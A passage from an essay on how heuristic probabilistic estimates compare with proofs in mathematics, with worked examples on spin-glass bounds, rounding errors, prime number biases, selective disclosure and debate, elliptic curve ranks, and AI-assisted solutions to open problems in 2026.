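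Someone who suspects this trick can check for it, because an odd number of true parts gives a simple equation for each clause, and we can solve 1,000 such equations for 100 unknowns by ordinary elimination. For a random formula, the equations almost certainly contradict each other, which rules out a solution hidden in this way. But the person hiding a solution could include a few clauses with exactly two true parts. The secret setting would still satisfy every clause, but the equations would contradict each other and elimination would fail to find it. A proof that a formula has no solution has to exclude this variation and all others.

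### Certifying the best arrangement

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model of disordered magnets that also makes a good test of certified bounds. It is easier to picture with people. We want to divide n people between two rooms, and each pair has a random score that is positive if they get along and negative if they don't. We add the score if they share a room and subtract it if they don't. If xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on person i's room, the quantity to maximise is

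(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the score of i and j, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

There are 2ⁿ arrangements, and the value of each one follows a bell curve with variance 2/n. The arrangements are not independent, since moving one person hardly changes the value, but treating them as independent gives an estimate of about 2√(ln 2) ≈ 1.665 for the best one. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick calculated 1.596, but their calculation also implied a negative entropy, which is impossible in their model. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found a better method, which gives 1.526. His method wasn't rigorous, but Michel Talagrand completed a proof of the result in 2006.

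Talagrand's theorem shows that the best value is close to 1.526 for nearly all large tables of scores. It doesn't guarantee this for any particular table. For that, we need a procedure that takes any table and returns a limit that is never below that table's best value.

One efficient procedure allows the xᵢ to be any numbers whose squares add up to n. The maximum is then the largest eigenvalue of the table W, which is easy to compute. Every arrangement into rooms is one of the allowed options, so no arrangement can exceed this maximum. For a large random table, this certified bound is about 2, or 31% above the true optimum.

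| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Treating the arrangements as independent | 1.665 |
| Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's calculation, 1975 | 1.596 |
| Parisi's method, 1979 | 1.526 |
| Certified bound from the largest eigenvalue | 2 |

*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives evidence that no efficient procedure can prove a bound below 2 for random tables. It describes how to make tables that contain a hidden arrangement with a value close to 2 but otherwise seem indistinguishable from random ones. A valid bound for such a table has to be close to 2 or higher, so a procedure that returned, say, 1.9 for ordinary random tables could tell the two kinds apart. The paper shows that a broad class of tests, those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, cannot do this. Some other test might, so the limit of 2 is well supported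 but not proved.

Only upper limits are difficult to prove. Finding a good arrangement proves that the optimum is at least that high. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK–model ground state free energy* (2025) reports a method that gets very close to the optimum in practice. Its 0.76 corresponds to about 1.52 here, because it counts each pair of people once instead of twice. We can therefore find a nearly optimal arrangement and still be unable to certify that nothing much better exists.

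### Rounding errors

Half-precision numbers have eleven significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by a fraction of up to u = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Suppose we add n = 10,000 numbers one at a time. If every rounding error is in the same direction, the errors can add up to about nu ≈ 4.9 times the combined size of the numbers. The usual worst-case bound, nu/(1 − nu), applies only if nu is less than 1, so it gives no guarantee here.

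If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel. Their total grows in proportion to √n instead of n, like a random walk's distance from its start, which gives √n × u ≈ 0.05. People who write numerical software had long used this as a rule of thumb. In 2019 Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary proved a bound of this form assuming independence, with an extra factor that depends on how much confidence we want.

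The assumption fails if we add 10,000 ones in half precision. The total is exact up to 2,048, but the next number that half precision can represent is 2,050. Adding 1 gives 2,049, which is halfway between them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back down to 2,048. This happens at every later step, so the final answer is 2,048, which is 80% too low. The total also stops at 2,048 if we add 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, which should add up to about 5,000, because each number is too small to round the total up to 2,050. The assumption is more reasonable when positive and negative numbers balance, since the running total stays small.

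One remedy is stochastic rounding, which makes the assumption true. The computer rounds up or down at random, with a higher chance of choosing the nearer number. It would round 2,049 up half the time. Michael Connolly, Higham and Mary showed in 2021 that the √n bound then holds with high probability over the computer's random choices, without any unproved assumption about the errors.

Another remedy is to change the order of the additions. If we add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 14 additions, so the worst-case error is about 14u, or 0.7%. This guarantee doesn't assume independence, takes a few lines to prove, and is smaller than the 5% estimate for adding the numbers one at a time.

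### Cheap proofs and expensive estimates

Weak conclusions are often easy to prove. ARC's example is that a neural network gets at least 0% of its answers right, which needs almost no argument. Stronger guarantees about networks generally need longer proofs, so an easy proof may not establish much.

A strong conclusion can also have a short proof if the relevant structure is simple and someone notices it. ARC describes a circuit with eight inputs that seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are. An OR gate combines the results of two halves that use the same inputs. Someone who notices only this OR gate would estimate that the output is TRUE three quarters of the time. Comparing where the NOT gates are in the two halves raises the estimate to 78%. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and together with the positions of the NOT gates, this means the halves always give opposite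 results, so the output must be TRUE. This proof compares 15 pairs of connections and 7 pairs of gates, whereas trying every combination of inputs would take 256 runs.

Estimates can also take a lot of work. The arithmetic may be short, but someone has to find the right structure first. Getting from Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's figure to Parisi's took four years, and explaining another pattern took far longer. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The default estimate is that the two remainders are equally common.

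Christiano and colleagues believe that for many decades nobody recognised the heuristic reason why primes lean towards a remainder of 3, rather than 1, when divided by 4. We should expect the two remainders to balance in a count that includes powers of primes, with each square counting as half a prime. The square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves have to lean towards 3 to restore the balance. The argument relies on a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before Alpöge.

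## Why does the ease of making an estimate limit its use?

People who estimated that primes are equally likely to leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4 reasoned correctly from what they knew. They had left out the squares of primes, and nothing in the calculation showed that anything was missing. Leaving things out also kept the calculation short. The link between the two is general:

1. An estimate uses the relations that someone has noticed, and a default value wherever nobody has noticed one.
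2. This makes it cheap, because the reasoner doesn't have to find out whether the defaults are right.
3. If a default is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too, sometimes completely, as it was for primes that differ by 1.
4. To exclude such an error, someone has to find out whether the defaults are right or establish the answer in another way.
5. So an estimate that is cheap for this reason cannot exclude error.

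The argument doesn't show that estimates are usually wrong. In a calculation with 50 million covariances, the ones left at 0 may really be 0, or they may cancel out, but the reasoner hasn't checked. The reasoner can't save work by checking only the defaults that matter, because identifying those requires knowing something about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the same situation outside mathematics. People making predictions presume that any factor not known to be relevant is irrelevant, since new factors keep turning up and nobody can check them all in advance.

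### True facts that make an estimate worse

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The default estimate of each is 0, so the estimate of A + B + C is also 0. Then someone proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. But B and C are both −1, so the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

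A better estimator wouldn't avoid this, because 1 is the sensible guess for anyone who knows A but not B or C. If the unknown signs behave like coin tosses, learning that A = 1 makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time and better the rest of the time, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. New information therefore improves estimates on average, but a reasoner can't tell whether it has improved a particular estimate.

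Proved limits, by contrast, never exclude the true value. Before anyone knows A, the sum must lie between −3 and 3. The proof that A = 1 narrows this range to between −1 and 3, and further proofs can only narrow it more. But the range doesn't show which value in it is most likely.

### Choosing which facts to reveal

Someone who wants to mislead can pick out the facts that push an estimate the wrong way. Imagine 100 unknown signs, of which 50 are plus and 50 are minus, so that their sum is 0. An advocate who wants the sum to look large reveals only plus signs, with a proof for each. The listener sees the following:

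| Signs revealed | Estimate of the sum | Proved range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −100 to 100 |
| 25 plus signs | +25 | −50 to 100 |
| All 50 plus signs | +50 | 0 to 100 |
| All 100 signs | 0 | 0 |

The advocate has said nothing false, and the listener ends up very confident in the estimate of +50. The 50 unknown signs typically add up to within about 7 of zero, so a true sum of 0 would be seven standard deviations from the estimate. The problem grows with the number of signs. A million signs would typically add up to within a thousand or two of 0, but an advocate could push the estimate to about +500,000.

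The same can happen with real mathematical considerations. Four corrections, two downward and two upward, moved the estimated probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution from 2.8% to 2.2%. Someone who mentioned only the downward corrections would get 1.4%, and someone who mentioned only the upward ones would get about 4.4%.

A listener who knows how the advocate chose which signs to reveal can correct for the selection. If the advocate has revealed every plus sign, the rest must be minus, and the sum is 0. In Pollock's terms, learning about the selection is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for treating the unrevealed signs as evenly balanced.

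But the right correction depends on details the listener may not know. Suppose the advocate reveals 20 plus signs and stops. If she looked at signs at random and didn't mention the minuses, she probably saw about 20 of those too, and the best estimate is 0. If she looked at only 20 signs and all of them happened to be plus, the best estimate is +20. A proof checker doesn't need to make this correction, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator can't make it if it sees only the arguments and not how someone selected them.

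### Two advocates

Adding a second advocate for the other side cancels the effect of selection, but the judge learns nothing about the sum until one side runs out of signs. If each advocate reveals one of the 100 signs per turn, the estimate stays close to 0 until then, even if the true sum is not 0. With 60 plus signs and 40 minus signs, for example, the true sum is 20, but the estimate stays near 0 until the minus side runs out after 40 rounds.

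Debate can also favour one side. Suppose there are 99 unknown numbers, of which 33 are +2 and 66 are −1. Their sum and average are both 0, so the default for each is 0. In each round, one advocate reveals a +2 and the other reveals a −1, so the estimate rises by 1. After 33 rounds the estimate is +33, although both advocates have told the truth and had equal time. It returns to 0 only if the advocate revealing the −1s can go on alone for another 33 turns.

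Christiano and colleagues use infinite sums to show that the debate may never recover. Give the number in position x a weight of 1/x^(2/3), so that the eighth counts for 1/4 and the thousandth for 1/100. If the numbers are random, with +2 half as common as −1, the weighted sum is finite with probability 1 and usually within a few units of 0. The advocates take turns, each starting with the numbers that have the most weight. The plus side gains more in each round than the minus side and never runs out of numbers. The estimate is close to +60 after a million rounds and keeps rising without limit.

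Giving the minus side two turns for each turn the plus side gets would cancel this growth. But the judge would know that only if they already knew how common the two kinds of number are.

Proving limits on the answer doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose we return to plain signs with the same weights, but replace any total above 1 with 1 and any total below −1 with −1. The answer must then lie between −1 and 1. But one advocate can reveal enough minus signs to bring the running total below −100. The remaining signs are very unlikely to make up the difference, so the estimate is practically −1. The other advocate can then reveal enough plus signs to bring the running total above 100, making the estimate practically 1. They can keep switching the estimate in this way forever because neither runs out of signs.

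Christiano and colleagues think that only "poorly behaved" quantities cause this much trouble, though they haven't found a precise definition of the term. The size of the problem depends largely on how much weight the unexamined cases have. If the weights were 1/x² instead, all the signs after the first hundred could together change the sum by less than 0.01, so it would hardly matter which ones an advocate revealed. The estimate is safe in that example because we can prove a limit on the effect of the unexamined signs. We have no such proof for the twin prime estimate, so its only protection is the long search for further relations.

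### Combining estimates

Building on several estimates at once is also risky. Suppose that each of a hundred claims has a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all depend on one assumption and fail in the same 1% of cases, it is 99%. If each claim fails in a different 1% of cases, one of them is false in every case, so the probability that all are true is 0. The individual probabilities are compatible with any answer from 0 to 99%, and choosing 37% means making another default assumption, that the claims are independent.

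In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is 0. Henry Kyburg raised the lottery puzzle that came up with probabilistic proofs in 1961, as a question about what it is reasonable to believe.

The same puzzle arises with primes. A number just above 10,000 has about an 11% chance of being prime, so each of the hundred numbers from 10,001 to 10,100 is probably not prime. Someone who therefore believed that each one is not prime would conclude that the range contains no primes. It contains 11, as the estimate predicts.

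Pollock solves the puzzle by rejecting the belief that any given ticket will lose. Our reason to think that ticket 1 will lose is no better than our reason to think the same of each of the others, and if all the others lose, ticket 1 must win. These reasons defeat one another, which he calls collective defeat. He also argues that if we were justified in believing flatly that a ticket would lose, we should never buy it. Yet in a lottery with a million one-dollar tickets and a billion-dollar prize, a ticket is worth about a thousand dollars on average. Kyburg, by contrast, thought it reasonable to believe of any single ticket that it will lose.

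Under Pollock's weakest-link principle, a deductive argument is as strong as its least justified premise. Where the premises do not conflict, he therefore doesn't think that having more of them in itself weakens the conclusion. He notes that an engineer designing a bridge will happily calculate the size of a girder from a hundred separate measurements. If support worked like probability, a hundred premises at 99% would support their conjunction to only 37%, and the engineer could not justify the result.

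A safety margin better explains what the engineer does, because it lets the girder hold even if a few of the hundred measurements are slightly off. If the design failed whenever a single measurement was wrong, and the measurements were independent, it would fail 63% of the time, and no sensible engineer would build it. Applied to probabilities, the weakest-link principle always gives the most favourable answer, here 99%, which is correct only if all the errors occur together.

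Pollock's principle does fit proofs from premises that are certain, but reasoning from estimates has to keep track of their probabilities and how their errors are related. The lottery then causes no difficulty. Someone who treats the hundred tickets as independent puts the probability that they all lose at 37%, and lowers it to 0 on learning that exactly one must win. The probability that any given ticket loses stays at 99%.

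Whether agreement between two estimates adds support depends on how the estimates are related. Say Brown and Smith both tell us that a president has been assassinated. According to Pollock, whether this is better evidence than one report depends on their community. Agreement makes a report more likely to be true where people report independently, but less likely where they back each other up only when they are lying. Similarly, Hardy and Littlewood's derivation of the twin prime constant supports the derivation from small primes only to the extent that the two would not fail for the same reason.

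### No sign of the last revision

Even if an estimate will eventually stop changing, the reasoner may be unable to tell when it has. Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* describe computer programs with this limitation. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, describes a program that produces an endless series of guesses. It solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and all correct. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, describes a machine that answers yes or no and may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be correct, but there need not be any way to tell that it is the last. Even after the machine has reached it, Putnam writes, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

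The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program. But a very simple procedure settles it in the limit. It answers "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The final answer is right for every program, and it changes at most once. Only a "yes" is certain, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

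If a signal marked the last revision, we could run the procedure until the signal appeared and then read off the answer. That would settle the question for every program in a finite time, which Turing proved impossible. So no one could fix the procedure by adding such a signal.

It helps to know the maximum number of times the machine can change its answer. If the maximum is three, the answer after the third change is final. After two changes, the answer may still be wrong, or it may never change again. Putnam worked out exactly which kinds of question a machine can answer with a fixed limit on the number of changes, and which it can answer with finitely many changes but no fixed limit.

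Some questions are too hard even for a machine with no limit on how many times it can change its answer before settling on one. One is whether a given program will print infinitely many numbers. We might answer "yes" whenever it prints one and go back to "no" after a long silence, but if the program keeps printing after longer and longer silences, we never stop changing our answer. Putnam's result implies that no other method works for every program. The twin prime conjecture may still be provable, because the result concerns a whole class of questions rather than any single one. But the conjecture is that there are infinitely many twin primes, so searching for them won't settle it, however long the search runs.

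Pollock makes a similar distinction for beliefs. A belief is justified if it survives the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would survive all possible relevant reasoning. He calls warrant "justification in the limit". *How to reason defeasibly* (1992) explains that a program could list the theorems of a formal system by going through every possible proof, without ever having to retract one, but that it generally can't list the warranted conclusions. A defeasible reasoner may have to retract and reinstate its conclusions indefinitely.

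Gold's and Putnam's programs settle on an answer whenever they solve a problem, but an estimate may never settle, as with the sum that two advocates kept moving between −1 and 1. If a reasoner took the signs in order, the running total would almost certainly approach the true value. So whether an estimate settles can depend on the order in which people raise the considerations.

Small corrections to an estimate aren't a reliable sign that it will soon stop changing. For a³ + b³ = c³, allowing for multiples of solutions left the estimated probability of a solution at 1, but a later discovery lowered it to 0.

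### What more effort can achieve

An estimate is easy to make because it relies on untested defaults, and those defaults, rather than a lack of effort, make it uncertain. More work produces certainty only if it rules out every remaining way the estimate could be wrong, so replacing only some of the defaults with facts doesn't turn it into a proof. Gourdon and Demichel's check of ten trillion zeros took a great deal of computing without proving the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the proof that adding numbers in pairs keeps rounding errors small takes only a few lines.

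Estimates wouldn't become more certain if proofs were easier to find. If an AI system could quickly prove or disprove any statement that interested us, we would have less need to estimate whether it was true.

A proof isn't always more useful than an estimate, because the bounds it certifies can be too loose to act on. The worst-case rounding bound, for example, gave no guarantee for a sum of 10,000 numbers. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which relying only on proved limits produces absurd estimates. A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that we can prove nothing else about them. If we treat A and B as unrelated and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, we estimate A × B as 1/4. But we can prove only that the product is 0 or 1, so an estimate that uses just the proved limits would be their midpoint, 1/2.

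The midpoint is also 1/2 for A × (1 − B), (1 − A) × B and (1 − A) × (1 − B). Together with A × B, these products cover the four possible combinations of A and B, so exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0. The four values must therefore add up to 1, but the midpoints add up to 2. The defaults do add up to 1, so someone who has to name a figure is better off with them, even though nobody has proved them.

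Another objection is that the argument seems to treat all unproved estimates alike, whether someone made them in a minute or experts have tried to overturn them for a century. A search for defeaters can add a lot of support without amounting to a proof. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that some relation would seriously change an estimate, and that each search would find it half the time if it exists. After five independent searches find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.35%. In the formula that allows for flawed arguments, this lowers the probability that the argument for the estimate is unsound.

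The calculation holds only if the searches are independent and could find the relation. If all five people try the same methods, the last four add little. And if 2 of the original 10 percentage points belong to relations that no known method would reveal, the chance never falls below about 2.2%, however many people search. This remaining doubt is hard to estimate because it concerns ideas that nobody has had yet.

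Searches for objections are especially valuable when they are made by people who want to overturn the estimate. If we know that a capable opponent has tried hard to find the strongest objection and found only a weak one, that is evidence that no strong objection is easy to find. We need to know which side the searcher is on, because a one-sided selection of facts is misleading if we take it to be neutral. The estimate for SHA-256 has this kind of support, though not a proof, because codebreakers have good reasons to look for patterns in its output and have found none that matter.

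## How often have such estimates been right?

Nobody can check whether any input to SHA-256 gives all zeros. To judge how far to trust estimates in general, we need cases where someone later found the answer.

Christiano and colleagues roughly estimated how widely the method applies by sampling at random from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. For more than 75% of the conjectures, they thought they could find a probabilistic argument that would convince them. Arguments using Cramér's random set would justify about 30% of the conjectures, and counts of expected solutions, like the one for Fermat's equation, about 6%. The exceptions were mostly statements they lacked the expertise to assess, and they guessed that a specialist could raise the share above 90%.

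These figures don't show how often the arguments lead to the truth. The problems on the list were open, so there were no known answers to check the arguments against. The people who looked for the arguments also judged them, and could easily have known which answer number theorists favoured. Christiano and colleagues advise against taking the figures too seriously. Without exact rules for such arguments, they can't tell how often someone could make an equally convincing case for a false claim.

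### A random walk that gave two right answers

We can now assess the random-walk argument for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the Möbius function μ(n). This function is 0 if some prime divides n more than once. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(N) be the sum of μ(1) through μ(N). Then M(10) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = −1.

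About 61% of the values are not 0. If we treat those as tosses of a fair coin, M(N) is the position of a random walk after 0.61N steps, and its typical distance from 0 is √(0.61N), or about 0.78√N.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every positive ε, this distance, |M(N)|, eventually stays below N^(1/2 + ε). A random walk obeys this limit with probability 1, so the estimate favours the hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof confirmed.

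In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured something stronger, that |M(N)| is less than √N for every N above 1. He had checked this up to 10,000. But the largest excursions of a random walk grow slightly faster than √N, so with probability 1 the walk exceeds Mertens's limit infinitely often. The random-walk argument that supports the Riemann hypothesis therefore counts against the Mertens conjecture.

The computed values suggested that the Mertens conjecture, |M(N)| < √N for all N > 1, was true. By 1979 Henri Cohen and François Dress had checked every N up to 7.8 billion, and |M(N)| stayed below 0.6√N except at some values of N below 200. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. They used very precise values of 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to show that |M(N)| must exceed √N somewhere, though they didn't find a particular N.

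Still, coin tosses are a poor model of M(N). At any given N, a random walk has about a 20% chance of being more than √N from 0, so M(N) should have exceeded Mertens's limit many times, starting at small N. At each power of ten from 10⁶ to 10¹⁴, M(N) lies within 0.34√N of 0. If these nine values came from independent random walks, the chance of that would be less than one in ten thousand.

The Möbius function is not random, and its connection with the zeros of the zeta function keeps the total much smaller than coin tosses would. Steven Gonek and Nathan Ng used the zeros to make a finer estimate, which needs further unproved assumptions. By their estimate, |M(N)|/√N still has no upper limit, but its record values grow only like (ln ln ln N)^(5/4), slowly enough to explain why direct searches found no counterexample. The cruder argument leaves out this connection. It still gave the right answer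 to both yes-or-no questions, but it would have misled anyone who used it to decide how far to search.

### Where the primes depart from chance

Chebyshev's bias, the slight lead of primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 over those that leave 1, was a small correction to the default estimate of equal numbers. Below one million, 39,322 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 39,175 leave 1, so the default estimate is almost exactly right about the proportions and fails only to predict which group leads. If we allow for the squares of primes, we should expect a lead of about 84, half the number of primes below 1,000, with fluctuations of a similar size. The actual lead is 147.

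Remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861, and in 1914 Littlewood proved that the lead changes infinitely often. In 1994 Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, who later checked Alpöge's proof, calculated that remainder 3 is ahead about 99.6% of the time on a logarithmic scale. They assumed a generalised Riemann hypothesis and that the zeros have no arithmetical relations with one another.

Helmut Maier found a more serious error in Cramér's model in 1985. In a Cramér set, a stretch of length (ln x)³ near x contains about (ln x)² members, and the percentage error shrinks towards 0 as x grows. Everyone knew that the model ignores small primes, but over stretches this long their effects seemed likely to average out. Maier proved that they don't. However large x gets, some stretches contain too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others contain too few. His argument runs as follows:

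1. Multiply together all the primes up to some limit z, and call the product P.
2. Make a table in which row r contains the numbers rP + 1, rP + 2, and so on up to rP + h.
3. Look at column j, which contains the numbers rP + j. If j has a prime factor in common with P, so does every number in the column, and the column contains practically no primes. For suitable z, the other columns share the primes almost equally.
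4. The number of primes in the table therefore depends on how many of the numbers from 1 to h have no prime factor up to z.

We would estimate that number by multiplying h by (1 − 1/p) for each prime p up to z. This treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is exactly true over P consecutive numbers, but h is far smaller than P. If h = z², the only numbers that qualify are 1 and the primes between z and h, and for large z there are about 11% fewer of them than estimated. The average row therefore has about 11% fewer primes than expected. The discrepancy is much smaller for longer rows, but Maier showed that some of it remains for rows as long as any fixed power of ln x.

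Such stretches are rare. Atle Selberg showed in 1943 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all stretches of this length contain the number of primes that Cramér's model suggests. The model is therefore reliable for a typical stretch but not for every stretch.

In 2016 Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan drew attention to a pattern that anyone with a list of primes could have seen. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending is equally common. By default, we would expect a prime that ends in 1 to be followed by each ending a quarter of the time. The first hundred million primes behave differently:

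| Last digit of the next prime | Default | Allowing for order | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 29.7% |
| 7 | 25% | 26% | 30.0% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 21.8% |

The third column includes a simple correction for the order in which candidates appear. After a number that ends in 1, the next candidates end in 3, 7, 9 and then 1. Near two billion, where the list ends, each candidate is prime with probability about 12%, so the next prime is more likely to end in a digit that comes earlier in this order.

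This explains much of the pattern but not why 7 is so common. A 7 can follow a 1 after a gap of 6, and primes that differ by 6 are twice as common as twin primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan applied Hardy and Littlewood's formulas to every gap and got an estimate that fits the counts closely. The estimate also implies that the percentages approach 25%, but very slowly. The bias surprised many number theorists, even though the formulas dated from 1923.

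### Elliptic curves of high rank

Mathematicians are still testing an estimate about elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. A standard procedure produces new solutions in fractions from known ones. As Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* (2024) explains, a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to describe all the others. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such solutions. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks have an upper limit.

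Experts have changed their minds more than once about whether there is a limit to the ranks of elliptic curves. Park, Poonen and colleagues recount in *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (2016) that André Néron said in 1950 that there was probably a limit. From the mid-1960s most experts thought there was none, perhaps because people kept finding curves of higher rank.

Park and colleagues then made an estimate that favours a limit. Just as Cramér replaced the primes with a random set, they replaced each curve with a random matrix, a square table of whole numbers. The matrices are alternating, meaning the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. The curve's rank corresponds to the number of independent ways to combine the rows and get zero. That number is nearly always 0 if the matrix has an even number of rows and 1 if it has an odd number,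 so if even and odd sizes are chosen equally often, ranks 0 and 1 each occur half the time. Other mathematicians had already conjectured this split for important families of curves.

Larger ranks become rarer as the curves get bigger. A curve's height H is whichever is larger of 4|A|³ and 27B². Park and colleagues choose the size of the matrices so that another of their features matches what mathematicians know and conjecture about elliptic curves. They can then prove that the probability of a rank of at least r in the model is roughly H^(−(r − 1)/24). The number of curves with height up to H is proportional to H^(20/24), so the number of them with rank at least r is roughly

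H^(20/24) × H^(−(r − 1)/24) = H^((21 − r)/24).

For r up to 20, the expected number of curves grows without limit. Above 21, it is finite even counting curves of every height, so the estimate is that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. Elkies and Klagsbrun (2020) report in *New Rank Records For Elliptic Curves Having Rational Torsion* that several different models give the same figure of 21.

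The record rank was already 28 when Park and colleagues made their estimate, and it rose to 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits Claude, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell with curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then found one of rank at least 32. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) states that this curve's rank is exactly 32 if two further conjectures are true.

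None of these curves contradicts the estimate, which allows any finite number of exceptions. Refuting it would require infinitely many curves of rank at least 22. In 2006 Elkies proved that infinitely many curves have rank at least 19, which is consistent with the estimate.

The high-rank curves are also far from a random sample. People find them by slicing special surfaces into infinitely many curves that all have high rank to begin with. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that searches of roughly 10¹⁹ curves had found three of rank at least 32, all with a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006.

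This estimate is hard to test because no single curve can refute it. It is especially imprecise for the curves people can find, because the formula leaves out a factor that grows more slowly than any power of H. For the rank-29 curve, A and B have more than 60 digits each, so H is above 10¹⁸⁰ and H^(1/24) is above 30 million. If we ignore the omitted factor, each further unit of rank should make curves of this height at least 30 million times rarer.

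The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that this curve came from a family with a guaranteed rank of 17 and had 12 more independent points. Park and colleagues suggest counting rank in such a family from its guaranteed rank instead of from zero. Even with that adjustment, a search through tens of trillions of curves should have found nothing much above rank 20. Either the missing factor is enormous at these sizes or the treatment of special families is wrong. Park and colleagues themselves report Elkies's objection that the heuristic isn't convincing until it can predict the ranks in such families.

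Better evidence comes from dividing the curves into 15 types according to their torsion, the solutions from which the standard procedure produces only finitely many others. The same method gives a limit for each type. Park and colleagues compared these limits with the ranks that people had proved to occur infinitely often:

| Torsion type | Estimated limit | Proved to occur infinitely often |
|---|---|---|
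| No torsion | 21 | 19 |
| ℤ/2ℤ | 13 | 11 |
| ℤ/3ℤ | 9 | 7 |
| ℤ/4ℤ | 7 | 6 |
| ℤ/6ℤ | 5 | 5 |

In all 15 cases the proved rank is no higher than the estimated limit, though any one of them could have been higher. Two types fit the estimates less well. As *Elliptic curves with torsion groups Z/8Z and Z/2Z × Z/6Z* (2021) points out, each has infinite families of curves with rank at least 3, which is also the estimated limit, so all but finitely many of these curves would need a rank of exactly 3. A widely believed conjecture links whether a curve's rank is odd or even to a sign, +1 or −1. One would expect the signs to be evenly split, but if the limit is correct, nearly all the signs in these families would have to be the same.

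Elkies and Klagsbrun's 2020 search found many curves above the estimated limits, but it beat the old records by only 1 despite being vastly larger than any earlier search. They took the small gain as a hint that ranks might stop growing.

### The problems solved in 2026

AI helped solve dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, as djbinder describes. These results could, in principle, show how often mathematicians' expectations are right.

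In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported results in its October release, or 21%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. In *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 found only about 50 manuscripts whose abstracts mentioned a disproof or counterexample.

We can't conclude that four expectations in five were right, because experts may have expected a counterexample, as many did for the Mertens conjecture. By OpenAI's own account, only 63% of the problems in the October release were fully solved, and another 27% were solved in special cases, which may leave the main question open.

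The solved problems may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,000 statements were true, and that the model settled 10% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones, producing 300 proofs and 80 counterexamples. It would produce the same numbers if only 2,000 were true and it settled 15% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones. Counterexamples make up 21% of the results in both cases, even though 75% of the statements are true in the first case and 50% in the second.

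Mathematicians may be surprised by a proof even if they already expected the theorem to be true. One of the October results was a quasi-Riemann theorem, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros with real parts up to 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". The random-walk argument already suggested that the theorem was true, so the surprise was that anyone could prove it.

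The reasons behind each expectation also matter. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. The main support for the conjecture was that in 80 years nobody had found an arrangement much better than a square grid. That support came from a failed search, not from calculating what to expect if nothing relates the distances. The failure of Erdős's conjecture is therefore weak evidence about arguments like the one for twin primes, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts in their favour. Neither count of the October results separates the problems by the kind of evidence behind the expectation.

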